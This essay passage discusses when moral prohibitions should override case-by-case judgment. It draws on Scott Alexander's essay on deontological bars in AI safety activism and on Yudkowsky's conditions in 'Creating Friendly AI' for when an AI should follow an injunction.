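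The best answer is that an injunction needs evidence that people tend to make the mistake it guards against. There is plenty of evidence that people who kill or rob for the greater good are usually wrong about the good it will do. There is no comparable evidence that people who question their leaders are usually wrong, and obedience to leaders has often been disastrous. But choosing rules this way requires estimates of how often people go wrong, the same kind of estimates the rules were supposed to make unnecessary. The advantage is that people can make these estimates in advance and check them against one another's.

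Scott Alexander's essay *What Deontological Bars?* shows how hard it is to find a general test for which acts to forbid. He wrote it because people who work on AI safety disagree about whether supporting the least irresponsible AI companies, or campaigning against AI with cruder kinds of mass politics, crosses a moral line. His clearest example of such a line is assassinating an elected leader. Far more people believe they can foresee that an assassination would turn out well than really can. Even someone who can should therefore suspect self-deception, or else accept that only a rule for everyone will work.

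Alexander first tries the rule that you should act only in ways everyone could. This forbids assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to disband its army, since the world would be better off if every country did. He then tries a rule against being the first to break a norm that other people generally keep. This lets Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let Alexander spread misinformation on his blog, because plenty of people online already do. His best version forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless complying would leave you at the mercy of people who don't. He cannot say how large a disadvantage would justify an exception, and he doubts that losing some particular percentage of his readers would make lying acceptable.

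This kind of vagueness matters more in a rule meant to guard against bad reasoning than in other rules. Alexander notes that some people will always be eager for a sign that a norm has stopped working so that they can break it.

A rule can also guard against the wrong fault. Yudkowsky imagines minds that greatly exaggerate the harm they do to others when they help themselves. Without a rule telling them to benefit themselves even when it seems to hurt the group, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. Some humans are closer to these minds than to Yudkowsky's revolutionaries. A very anxious person who sees danger to others in everything they do may need permission to act more than they need another prohibition.

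### Which acts suit a rule

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky says that an injunction makes sense for an AI when the AI would break the rule by mistake more often than correctly, or when its mistaken violations would do far more harm than its correct ones would do good. These conditions correspond to the false-report probability and the loss L in the comparison of two policies. Killing someone because of a private revelation meets both conditions, if we set aside promises of astronomical numbers of lives. Such a killing is also easy to recognise and impossible to undo.

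Prohibitions make better rules than commands do. A person can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing, whereas a command to prevent disasters by any means would require whatever seemed necessary. If a man under that command had a delusion that a stranger was about to destroy the city, he would have to kill the stranger. Petrov's duty to pass on missile warnings was also a command, and obeying it could have contributed to a nuclear war. A prohibition on launching missiles unless both satellites and radar showed an attack would have guarded against the false satellite warning he received.

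Case-by-case judgment is better when a mistake would do little harm. A rule to ignore every strange experience would stop people from opening a window after a doubtful warning about gas, or from seeing a doctor when they hear voices.

A rule about what to do need not restrict what a person investigates or believes. Someone who has resolved never to kill for an angel can still photograph it, ask a friend what they see, and change their mind about whether it is real. If the angel turns out to be real, they can ask it to find another way to save the city.
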